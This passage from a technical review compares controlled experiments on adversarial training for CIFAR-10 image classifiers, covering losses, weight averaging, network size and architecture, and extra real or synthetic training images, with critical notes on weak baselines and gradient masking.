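Gowal and colleagues didn't find the same sensitivity to weight decay. Their WRN-28-10 reached 50.72% with a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 50.80% with 5 × 10⁻⁴, although removing weight decay lowered the result by about five points. The two teams used different networks and schedules, and Pang and colleagues kept the learning rate high for 100 of their 110 epochs, which gave models with little weight decay a long time to overfit. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the larger weight decay still gave better robustness when Pang and colleagues moved the learning rate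 drops forward to epochs 40 and 45. The gain from weight decay evidently depends on the rest of the training setup, but neither study establishes why.

Several other routine choices have effects larger than the gain from TRADES. When Pang and colleagues replaced the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 44.04%. In a WRN-34-10, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 50.17%, and raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of that accuracy. Training on CIFAR-10 alone, Gowal and colleagues lost 3.3 points by lowering the learning rate along a smooth cosine curve instead of in two drops.

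Label smoothing has a smaller and less certain effect. It replaces the usual target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with a softer one:

$$\hat{y} = (1-\gamma)\,y + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

K is the number of classes, so on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.1 the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Pang and colleagues found that smoothing raised accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 0.8 points on both a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10. Gowal and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose and fell with no clear pattern as γ increased, so the best-of-five figure in the first table may be mostly luck. Smoothing also makes a network less confident, which can weaken gradient attacks. On the WRN-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at γ = 0.2 while accuracy under PGD-10 kept rising up to 0.4, so at least some of the PGD-10 gain beyond 0.2 came from PGD failing to find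 adversarial examples that exist.

Pang and colleagues also combined some of these settings and described the gains as "not ideally additive". On the WRN-34-10, label smoothing at 0.2 gained 0.81 points and a smoother activation function gained 0.51. Together they gained 0.72, less than label smoothing alone.

When the team raised the weight decay of TRADES from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, it overtook the best published models trained without extra data on the AutoAttack ranking. Several of those models used newer methods that had been reported to improve on TRADES. Researchers who tune their own method carefully but copy an older method's score from its paper can easily measure a gain of two or three points that has nothing to do with the new method, so a claimed gain of that size needs a baseline retrained with the same settings.

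### MART and the decoupled KL loss

MART gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about. With x′ for the attacked image, its loss is

$$L_{\text{MART}} = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{i\ne y}p_i(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The first two terms raise the probability of the correct class and lower that of its strongest rival. The third is the TRADES penalty multiplied by 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the network gives the correct class on the clean image. The multiplier is 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 0.8 when it is 20%, so the loss penalizes a change in the second prediction sixteen times as heavily.

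In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, MART did as well as TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, but with extra images it was no better than plain adversarial training. The large MART model, a WRN-70-16 trained with extra images, scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under stronger attacks. The team's best TRADES model, which used the same network and also had extra images, scored 67.16% under a 40-step PGD attack and 65.87% under the stronger attacks. A comparison based on PGD would have put MART almost four points ahead, but under the stronger attacks it was about five points behind.

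PGD can also understate the robustness lost when a training change raises clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues tested a method that stops each training attack shortly after it fools the model. One version raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by four points but lowered its robust accuracy by 0.4 points under PGD-10 and 2.5 points under AutoAttack.

The decoupled KL loss, which Cui and colleagues published in 2024, starts from an identity. Let z be the raw scores for the clean image and z′ those for the attacked one. The KL divergence in TRADES has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler terms:

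$$\tfrac14\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\big[(z_i-z_j)-(z'_i-z'_j)\big]^2 \;-\; \sum_i p_i(x)\log p_i(x')$$

The weights wᵢ equal pᵢ(x). In the first term, training treats the weights and the attacked scores as constants and adjusts only the clean scores, so that the gaps between them match the gaps between the attacked scores. In the second term, training treats the clean prediction as a constant and moves the attacked prediction towards it.

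Cui and colleagues separated the terms of the loss and then changed the first term in two ways. It can now adjust the attacked scores as well as the clean ones, and its weights come from the average prediction for the image's class, so one badly misjudged image has less influence. Their WRN-34-10 leads the adversarial weight perturbation entry on the leaderboard by 0.92 points, but routine settings alone could account for that gap. The loss's advantage also shrinks when training includes synthetic images.

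### Training against a larger limit

Training against a stronger attacker than the one used in the test is a simple alternative to a new loss. Gowal and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in training from 8/255 to 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 but still tested at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 alone, this brought plain adversarial training almost level with TRADES.

The two changes combine well only under some conditions. The table compares what a larger limit adds to each loss.

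| Training limit | Extra images | Gain for plain training | Gain for TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8/255 | no | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| 9.6/255 | no | +1.01 | +0.59 |
| 8.8/255 | yes | +0.31 | −0.24 |
| 9.6/255 | yes | +0.36 | −0.81 |

The effects in the first row are almost perfectly additive. In the last row, the larger limit gains a little with plain training but loses almost a point with TRADES, an interaction of −1.17 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain an interaction that large, though it could explain those in the middle rows. Gowal and colleagues suggest that TRADES already controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy, which a larger limit also shifts. If so, combining the two may shift the balance too far.

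### Averaging and perturbing the parameters

Weight averaging doesn't alter training itself. After each update, the trainer also updates the running average θ′:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With a decay rate τ of 0.995, each step adds 0.5% of the current parameters to the average, so the average mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. Gowal and colleagues report gains of 1.41 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.73 points with extra images. But in their detailed results, the best model on CIFAR-10 alone reaches 52.31%, a gain of 1.51 points.

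Those figures come from the best of nine decay rates, so they are somewhat optimistic. With a single rate of 0.995, averaging still gains 1.30 and 0.73 points. The choice of rate matters, because at 0.999 averaging gains 1.41 points on CIFAR-10 alone but loses 1.25 with extra images.

Gowal and colleagues noticed that the averaged model stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, whereas the unaveraged model passed its peak so quickly that early stopping could miss it. Averaging may therefore help partly by making early stopping more reliable. Another team, whose work they summarise, also found that averaging helps and attributed the benefit to a flatter loss, which barely changes when the parameters change slightly.

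Adversarial weight perturbation aims for a flat loss directly, through its attack on the parameters:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The set 𝒱 limits how far the parameters may move. At each step, the trainer generates adversarial images as usual, then finds a small change v to the parameters that raises the loss on those images. It computes the gradient with the changed parameters and uses it to update the original ones. A network can keep its loss low only if nearby parameter values also give a low loss.

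Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from weight perturbation in a controlled experiment in *S2O*, where they used it as a baseline for their own method. Adding it to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.6% to 51.7% on a ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 56.2% on a WRN-34-10. These are the largest gains over TRADES from any change to the loss or procedure in these experiments. Their TRADES baseline may be a little weak, however. Pang and colleagues reached 53.83% with the same loss, network and weight decay, which would reduce the gain on the WRN-34-10 from 3.5 points to 2.4.

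Averaging and weight perturbation both seem to flatten the loss, so their benefits may overlap. Gowal and colleagues expected weight perturbation to improve their recipe, but thought that averaging might already have a similar effect.

### Second-order weight statistics

Jin and colleagues developed S2O, short for second-order statistics optimization, from a theoretical bound on the gap between robust error on training images and on new ones. Earlier bounds of this type assumed that random variations in a network's weights are independent. Theirs allows for correlations, and it becomes tighter as the correlations get weaker. S2O therefore adds a penalty on an estimate of these correlations to the training loss:

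$$\alpha\,\big(\|A_{x}\|_F^2+\|A_{x'}\|_F^2\big)$$

The trainer computes A by averaging the product of each pair of activations feeding the network's last layer, inverting the resulting matrix and rescaling it so that every diagonal entry is 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of two such matrices, one for clean images and one for attacked images. With two activations and an off-diagonal entry r, each matrix contributes 2 + 2r², so training lowers the penalty by pushing r towards zero. The computation made each epoch about 20% slower on a ResNet-18.

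The benefit of S2O looks larger under PGD than under AutoAttack. With α = 0.1, S2O raised the accuracy of a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 by 2.3 points under PGD-20 and by 1.2 under AutoAttack. With α = 0.3, it raised accuracy by 1.5 points under PGD-20 but lowered it by 0.6 under AutoAttack.

The results with TRADES and weight perturbation show whether the gain survives on a better recipe:

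| Network | Base recipe | AutoAttack, without S2O | With S2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES and weight perturbation | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES and weight perturbation | 56.2% | 55.9% |

On the ResNet-18, the gains from S2O and weight perturbation are nearly additive. On the WRN-34-10, adding S2O to TRADES gained 1.4 points, but adding it to TRADES with weight perturbation lost 0.3, an interaction of −1.7 points. Under PGD-20, the latter addition appeared to gain almost 1.5 points. The 54.1% reached by TRADES with S2O is also only 0.3 points above the better-tuned TRADES model of Pang and colleagues.

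Jin and colleagues' strongest CIFAR-10 baseline was a WRN-28-10 from 2022, trained with 1 million synthetic images. Five more epochs of training with S2O raised its accuracy from 61.0% to 61.4%. They didn't compare this with five more epochs without the S2O penalty, so the extra training itself could be responsible for the gain. The 2022 baseline is also about six points below the WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained in 2023, and almost 13 below the leaderboard's top model. S2O's CIFAR-10 gains therefore come from weak and middling recipes, and are little evidence about whether it would improve the best current ones.

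## Controlled experiments on model size and architecture

Making a Wide ResNet about seven times larger without changing the training recipe adds two to three points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than a better loss usually adds. Changes to a network's design have smaller or less certain effects. The best result comes from replacing the Wide ResNet with a vision transformer, but other things changed at the same time.

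### Depth and width

A Wide ResNet consists mainly of residual blocks. Each block passes its input through two convolutional layers and adds the result to the input. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces one channel of output. Doubling the network's depth roughly doubles the number of parameters, while doubling its width, or the number of channels in each layer, roughly quadruples the number of parameters because each layer then has twice as many filters and each filter reads twice as many channels.

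Gowal and colleagues trained networks of twelve sizes with plain adversarial training. Each cell below gives the robust accuracy with CIFAR-10 alone, then with 500,000 extra images.

| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
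| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

Increasing depth seems to improve robustness more than increasing width when parameter count and training time are held fixed. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 have nearly the same number of parameters and each take about five hours to train, but the deeper WRN-46-15 is more robust by 0.96 points on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.66 points with extra images. If every size varies between runs as much as the baseline does, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of about a third of a point. Together, the two results are therefore fairly good evidence for depth, but small irregularities in the grid, such as the dip at WRN-34-15, could easily be noise.

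The gains from depth and width are nearly additive. On CIFAR-10 alone, going from 28 to 46 layers at width 10 gains 1.22 points, and going from width 10 to width 20 at 28 layers gains 0.98. These sum to 2.20 points, and WRN-46-20, which combines both changes, gains 2.44. With extra images, the sum is 2.48 points and the actual gain is 2.73.

The gains from model size and extra images are also nearly additive in this grid. The largest network beats the smallest by 2.44 points without extra images and 2.73 with them. The extra images may increase the gain from width slightly more than the gain from depth. Averaged over the four depths, doubling the width adds 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.8 with extra images.

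This is weaker evidence than the leaderboard's that large networks need more images. Leaderboard teams that added no images gained only 0.7 to 0.8 points by going from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20, whereas Gowal and colleagues gained 1.73. Their starting recipe was less robust than most on the leaderboard, so a larger network may have had more room to improve it.

### Two networks instead of one

Extra parameters can also go into a second network. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, averaged the predicted probabilities of two WRN-28-10s and attacked and trained the pair as if it were a single model. They compared it with a WRN-28-15, which has about as many parameters as the pair, under 500 steps of PGD:

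| Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One WRN-28-10 | 44% |
| One WRN-28-15 | 47% |
| Two WRN-28-10s, trained separately | 47% |
| Two WRN-28-10s, trained as one model | 52% |

The pair trained separately did no better than the wider network, so averaging alone can't explain the five-point lead. Joint training also doesn't make each member robust on its own. In an ensemble of four jointly trained networks, the members scored between 23.7% and 43.9% individually, while the ensemble scored 49.7%.

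The lead is probably somewhat overstated, because these experiments predate AutoAttack and averaging probabilities can weaken the gradients that PGD follows when the ensemble's members are very confident. To address the gradient problem, Grefenstette and colleagues wrote stronger attacks for the four-network ensemble, which lowered its accuracy from about 52% to 49.7%. They didn't report results for these attacks on the pair.

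### Activation functions

The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. SiLU, also called Swish, has a similar shape but no corner:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes zero, while SiLU's changes gradually and is 0.5 at zero. Xie and colleagues argued in 2020 that this difference matters for adversarial training because both the attack and the parameter updates use gradients. In Gowal and colleagues' summary of the argument, a smooth function lets a weak training attack find harder adversarial examples and provides better gradients for updating the parameters. Xie and colleagues found support for this argument on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using PGD with few steps during training.

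On CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps during training, the pattern is much less clear:

| Activation | Smooth at zero | CIFAR-10 alone | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Leaky ReLU | no | 51.00% | 58.55% |
| SiLU | yes | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| GELU | yes | 50.66% | 59.37% |
| Softplus | yes | 50.61% | 57.83% |
| ELU | yes | 49.20% | 56.48% |

SiLU scores highest in both columns. Gowal and colleagues report gains of 0.80 and 1.13 points over ReLU, although their detailed results show a gain of only 0.60 for CIFAR-10 alone. Smoothness doesn't predict robustness here, since softplus and ELU are also smooth but do worse than ReLU, while leaky ReLU isn't smooth and does slightly better. GELU, whose shape is close to SiLU's, gains almost a point with extra images and nothing without them. The team concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice".

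The strength of the training attack might explain the disagreement. If smooth functions help mainly by making weak attacks more effective, they should help less when the attack already takes ten steps. The two studies also used different datasets, so this explanation is still a guess.

### Design rules for convolutional networks

Peng, Xu and colleagues (*Robust Principles*, 2023) tried to settle such disagreements by testing design changes on ImageNet and then checking them on CIFAR-10. They modified a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with about 26 million parameters, and trained each version with a fast method using a single attack step from a random starting point. The unmodified network was 30.59% accurate under PGD-10 with perturbations limited to 4/255.

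| Change to the ResNet-50 | Gain in accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|
| First layers shrink the image less abruptly | +2.49 |
| First layer cuts the image into separate 4 × 4 patches | +1.09 |
| The same, with patches that overlap as much as possible | +2.61 |
| First layer has 96 channels instead of 64 | +1.47 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation blocks | +2.05 |
| SiLU | +3.48 |
| GELU | +2.53 |
| SiLU with a trainable shape | +3.17 |

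The patch experiments suggest that a network loses robustness if its first layers discard detail too quickly. The gain was 1.09 points when the 4 × 4 window moved four pixels at a time, 1.82 points at three pixels, 2.24 at two and 2.61 at one. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary overlapping convolutions that leave some of the downsampling to a later layer.

A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages through a small network and uses the output to strengthen or weaken each channel. An earlier study had found that these blocks reduce robustness on CIFAR-10, but it had used a reduction ratio of 16, so the small network's middle layer had one sixteenth as many units as there were channels. When Peng and colleagues varied the ratio from 2 to 64 in a Wide ResNet, robustness fell as the ratio rose, and above 32 it was lower than without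 the blocks. They recommend a ratio of 4.

Their rule for depth and width uses a ratio averaged over the stages of a network, which are groups of blocks that work at the same image resolution. For a network with n stages, where stage i has Wᵢ channels and Dᵢ blocks,

$$\text{width–depth ratio}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

The sum leaves out the last stage, because reducing its capacity tends to improve robustness. In a ResNet-50, the first three stages have 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks, so the ratio is (21.3 + 32 + 42.7) / 3 = 32. The team trained randomly chosen networks of about this size and found that the most robust ones had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, which makes them deeper and narrower than usual. The CIFAR-10 grid shows a similar pattern, since WRN-46-15 has a ratio of about 51 and the less robust WRN-28-20 has a ratio of 120.

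The full set of rules helps much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It raised a ResNet-101's accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.78% to 46.26% on ImageNet, and a WRN-70-16's from 65.02% to 66.33% on CIFAR-10. With the strongest training recipe, which used 50 million synthetic images, the redesigned WRN-70-16 reached 71.07%, compared with 70.69% for the ordinary version that Wang and colleagues trained with the same number of images and epochs. That gain of 0.38 points is below the one to three points that Peng and colleagues claim for CIFAR-10 in general, and it is small enough to be due to chance. The gain may be small because that recipe leaves less room for a better design to improve robustness.

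### Replacing the Wide ResNet with a transformer

Wu and colleagues went further and replaced convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide each CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches of 2 × 2 pixels and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention estimates how relevant each patch is to every other one and updates each list with an average of information from all the patches, weighted by relevance. Unlike a convolution, which combines only neighbouring positions, a transformer has to learn from data which patches are related. Wu and colleagues attributed transformers' earlier failures on small datasets to overfitting, which they expected synthetic images to prevent.

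They followed the recipe of Wang and colleagues closely, using the TRADES loss, weight averaging and the same 50 million synthetic images. They changed the optimiser, β and the amount of label smoothing, and used the final model instead of stopping early. Their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, 0.62 points more than the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues. ViT-B/2 has 85 million parameters, compared with 267 million for the WRN-70-16, and needs 44% less computation to classify an image.

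Part of the transformer's 0.62-point lead comes from tuning. Wu and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/2 with a β of 5 and label smoothing of 0.1, the values they took from Wang and colleagues for their own Wide ResNet experiments. It scored 71.07%, which cuts the lead to 0.38 points. ViT-B/2 is therefore best described as matching the much larger Wide ResNet.

Larger transformers and longer training both improved on this result:

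| Network | Epochs | Robust accuracy | Gain over the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.31% | |
| ViT-L/2, 302 million parameters | 2,000 | 72.17% | +0.86 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.52% | +1.21 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97% | +3.66 |

The table can't show whether size and training time reinforce each other. The last model gained 3.66 points, more than the sum of the separate gains (2.07 points), but it trained for 10,000 epochs, while the longer ViT-B/2 run lasted only 6,000. The difference could come from an interaction or from the additional 4,000 epochs. Training a ViT-L/2 for 6,000 epochs or a ViT-B/2 for 10,000 would separate the two effects.

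The team did train all four combinations for a different threat model, which limits the ℓ2 norm of the changes to 0.5. The larger network alone added 0.27 points, training for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 added 0.46, and both together added 0.66. This is close to the sum of the separate gains, 0.73, although effects this small are hard to tell from noise.

ViT-L/2 can also be compared with a network of roughly equal size, the WRN-70-16. It has 13% more parameters and was 1.48 points more robust after 2,000 epochs. However, it probably needs considerably more computation, since each of its training steps took about 3.3 times as long as ViT-B/2's. After 10,000 epochs, it was 1.26 points more robust than the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, which was trained for the same number of epochs on more and better synthetic images. This second comparison is the strongest evidence that the transformer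 itself helps, although the two recipes differ in other ways.

The new optimiser doesn't explain the transformer's lead. Wu and colleagues replaced stochastic gradient descent with Lion, which gives every parameter a step of the same size and uses gradients only to choose its direction. A WRN-28-10 trained with Lion scored 67.42%, compared with 67.31% for the original trained with stochastic gradient descent. ViT-B/2 does need Lion, because with stochastic gradient descent its clean accuracy was only 75.06%, about 19 points lower than with Lion. Changing the network without changing the optimiser would therefore have suggested that transformers don't work here.

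Synthetic images matter even more. The team varied their share of the training data for ViT-B/2, using 1,000 epochs and a 40-step PGD attack, so these scores are higher than AutoAttack would give:

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
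| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Without synthetic images, the transformer is no better than a good Wide ResNet. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10 alone that scored 85.29% on clean images and 58.22% under a 40-step PGD attack. The transformer's advantage seems to depend on the added images, which would mean that the architecture and the extra data reinforce each other. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differ and the transformer was trained without early stopping, which would have limited robust overfitting.

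Wu and colleagues also take the table to show that transformers need more data than Wide ResNets, for which Wang and colleagues had found 80% synthetic images to be best. The exact position of the peak is weak evidence for this, because the scores at 80%, 90% and 100% lie within a quarter of a point of one another. The 16.9-point rise from no synthetic images to 90% is much better evidence.

### A plug-in module from 2026

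A cheaper approach keeps the existing network and adds a small component. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, proposed a module called A3 that rescales the channels near the end of a network. It averages each channel over the image and uses a trainable matrix to produce a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each channel. It then adds up the absolute activations in all channels, giving s₁, and those in the masked channels, giving s₂, and computes

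$$f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)},\qquad z_{\text{out}}=z\,\big[1-f\,m-(1-f)(1-m)\big]$$

Suppose s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, so f is about 0.67. A channel with a mask value of 1 shrinks to 33% of its original strength, and one with a mask value of 0 shrinks to 67%. During training, the module also makes an amplified copy by adding the same fractions instead of subtracting them. Two extra losses train the network to do better with the weakened activations than with the amplified ones, and to give similar scores to clean and attacked images. The module increases the parameter count of a WRN-34-10 by less than 1%.

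With plain adversarial training, A3 raised the accuracy of a WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack from 48.18% to 51.62%. But the baseline was weak, since Gowal and colleagues reached 51.18% with plain adversarial training on the same network and Pang and colleagues reached 52.19%. With TRADES, A3 reached 51.41%, below the 53.83% that Pang and colleagues had reached with a tuned TRADES model six years earlier. A3's 3.4-point gain may therefore mostly disappear with a well-tuned recipe.

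Results on a ResNet-18 also raise doubts about what the module does. Gonçalves and colleagues tested the trained network with the module switched on and off:

| ResNet-18 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Under AutoAttack, 2.4 points of the 3.0-point gain remain when the module is off, so most of the gain must come from how the network was trained. Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. This large gap suggests that the rescaling mainly makes PGD less effective, which is a form of gradient masking. Gonçalves and colleagues checked for masking and found that accuracy falls as attacks take more steps or have a larger limit, and that gradient attacks beat the gradient-free Square Attack. Popovic and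 colleagues had already shown that a defence can pass such checks and still mask gradients. An attack written for the module, like the one that reversed MeanSparse's gain on the leaderboard, would be a better test.

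## Controlled experiments on training data

In controlled experiments, extra training images raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six to ten points, more than a better loss or a larger network does. Researchers get these images by collecting unlabelled photographs and labelling them with a classifier, generating synthetic images, or altering the images they already have. The search for extra data began after Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a simple model, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning.

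### Unlabelled photographs with guessed labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, with no attacks, on the labelled images.
2. Let it label the extra images. Its guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets.

With n labelled images (x, y) and m extra images x̃ with pseudo-labels ỹ, the last step minimises

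$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)+w\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$$

The weight w controls how much the extra images count. These experiments used TRADES as the robust loss. The procedure works because an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels about 95% of new images correctly.

Carmon and colleagues adversarially trained a network with 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the uncurated web collection from which CIFAR-10 also comes. It kept 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model. AutoAttack later lowered these scores to 59.53% and 53.08%, but most of the lead remained. A network trained on the same images with the ordinary loss instead of adversarial training had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

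The house-number dataset SVHN has 531,000 extra images with known labels, so the team could measure how much robust accuracy is lost by training on guessed labels instead of true ones. Adding the extra images with guessed labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Using the true labels instead added at most one more point.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, ran a similar test by hiding most of CIFAR-10's labels. With 4,000 labelled images alone, the best existing method reached 32.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 55.5%. Guessed labels therefore produced about 94% of the improvement that true labels did. The paper reports 97.6%, which appears to be the ratio of the two final accuracies.

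Their method combined pseudo-labels with a loss that needs no labels, essentially the TRADES penalty applied to the unlabelled images. The combination did better than either part alone.

Uesato and colleagues also made the pseudo-labels worse on purpose, by training the labelling classifier on fewer images. Robust accuracy stayed roughly level as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% of the labels wrong, the network's robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of a network trained without the unlabelled images. In ordinary training, each additional point of labelling error lowered clean accuracy by almost 0.8 points.

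Their explanation is that most of an adversarially trained network's failures under attack occur on images it classifies correctly until someone alters them. The network lacks stability, and even a photograph of a cat labeled "dog" can train it to keep the same answer when the pixels change slightly.

### Choosing which photographs to add

Most of the 80 million photographs don't fit any of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so researchers have to select which ones to use. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues used the method of Carmon and colleagues to remove duplicates of test images, score the remaining photographs with an ordinary classifier, and keep the highest-scoring ones in each class. A larger selection therefore contains all the images in a smaller one, plus lower-scoring ones. Uesato and colleagues ranked photographs in a similar way, but only used those returned by web searches for the class names.

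| Photographs added | Uesato and colleagues, 34-layer network | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.58% | 50.80% |
| 100,000 | 52.64% | |
| 200,000 | 53.35% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 48.99% | 59.12% |
| 1 million | | 58.89% |

The columns come from different attacks and training losses, so only the trend within each is informative. When Uesato and colleagues went from 200,000 to 500,000 photographs, robust accuracy fell by more than four points and clean accuracy fell from 85.85% to 78.34%. They attributed the drop to irrelevant images in the larger set. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.83 points of robust accuracy from the same increase, then lost 0.23 by going to a million, which is within the noise. Both results fit the idea that more photographs help until the relevant ones run out. How many photographs it takes to reach that point seems to depend on how the team selects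 them.

The results of Uesato and colleagues also show how much a weak attack can exaggerate the benefit of extra data. With 200,000 photographs, their network beat TRADES by 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.77 under MultiTargeted, the stronger attack used in the table. The network was underfitting: its robust accuracy was low even on the training images. Increasing its depth to 106 layers raised its robust accuracy under MultiTargeted to 56.30%.

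When Gowal and colleagues used another classifier to choose and label a new set of 500,000 photographs, robust accuracy rose by 0.71 points, from 58.41% to 59.12%. This gain is nearly three times the standard deviation of a single run. Either the choice of photographs or their labels could be responsible, although the experiments with wrong labels suggest that the choice matters more.

Changing the ratio of original to added images in each training batch raised robust accuracy by 0.95 points, without any new images. In the baseline, half of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the 500,000 photographs. Since there are ten times as many photographs, each original image appeared ten times as often as each added one. With 30% original images and 70% added ones, each original image appeared only about 4.3 times as often. This was the best of several ratios, so the true gain may be a little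 smaller. Raising the share of original images steadily reduced robust accuracy towards its level without extra data.

### Synthetic images from a generator trained on the same data

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn the collection because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced it with images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They pseudo-labeled the generated images using an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 images, then adversarially trained a new network on a mixture of original and generated images.

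Generated images can improve robustness even though the generator has no training data that isn't also available to the robust network. Robust overfitting shows that the network doesn't learn everything those data contain. The generator produces new images that resemble the originals without copying them, so the network has to learn answers that hold for a wider range of images.

Gowal and colleagues stated conditions under which training on synthetic images can match training on unlimited real ones. For a network of limited size, two conditions are enough:

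- The labelling classifier is right about every realistic image.
- The generator produces each kind of image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.

No generator meets the second condition exactly. For a network of unlimited size, two weaker requirements can replace it. The generator must have some chance of producing every kind of realistic image, and it must never produce adversarial examples that fool the labelling classifier. A large enough network can learn the right answers for realistic images even if it also has to learn many unrealistic ones. These idealised conditions don't show how much a particular generator will help a real network.

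As an extreme test, the team modelled each class with a Gaussian distribution fitted to its 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples per class. The samples are blurred patches of colour, yet at the best mixture, with 80% original images in each batch, they raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%. Ten runs without synthetic images had varied by ±0.39 points, and the team picked the best of several mixtures, so this is only moderate evidence that such images help. Better generators leave much less doubt:

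| Source of 1 million images | FID | Test images matched | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images | | | 54.44% |
| Gaussian samples | 117.62 | 12.2% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 33.8% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.1% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 48.3% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 49.1% | 60.73% |

VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. DDPM is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image in many small steps. The third column estimates how much of the variety in real images each generator covers. The team matched each of 10,000 synthetic images to the most similar test image, and the column gives the share of test images matched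 at least once.

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but robust accuracy was 2.56 points lower when training used its images. Gowal and colleagues pointed out that StyleGAN2's images lay slightly closer to the training set, a sign of mild memorisation, and covered the test set slightly less well. These differences may not explain the whole gap, because they are small and the team warned that its measure of similarity was crude. Training on DDPM images alone gave better results than training on the 50,000 original images alone.

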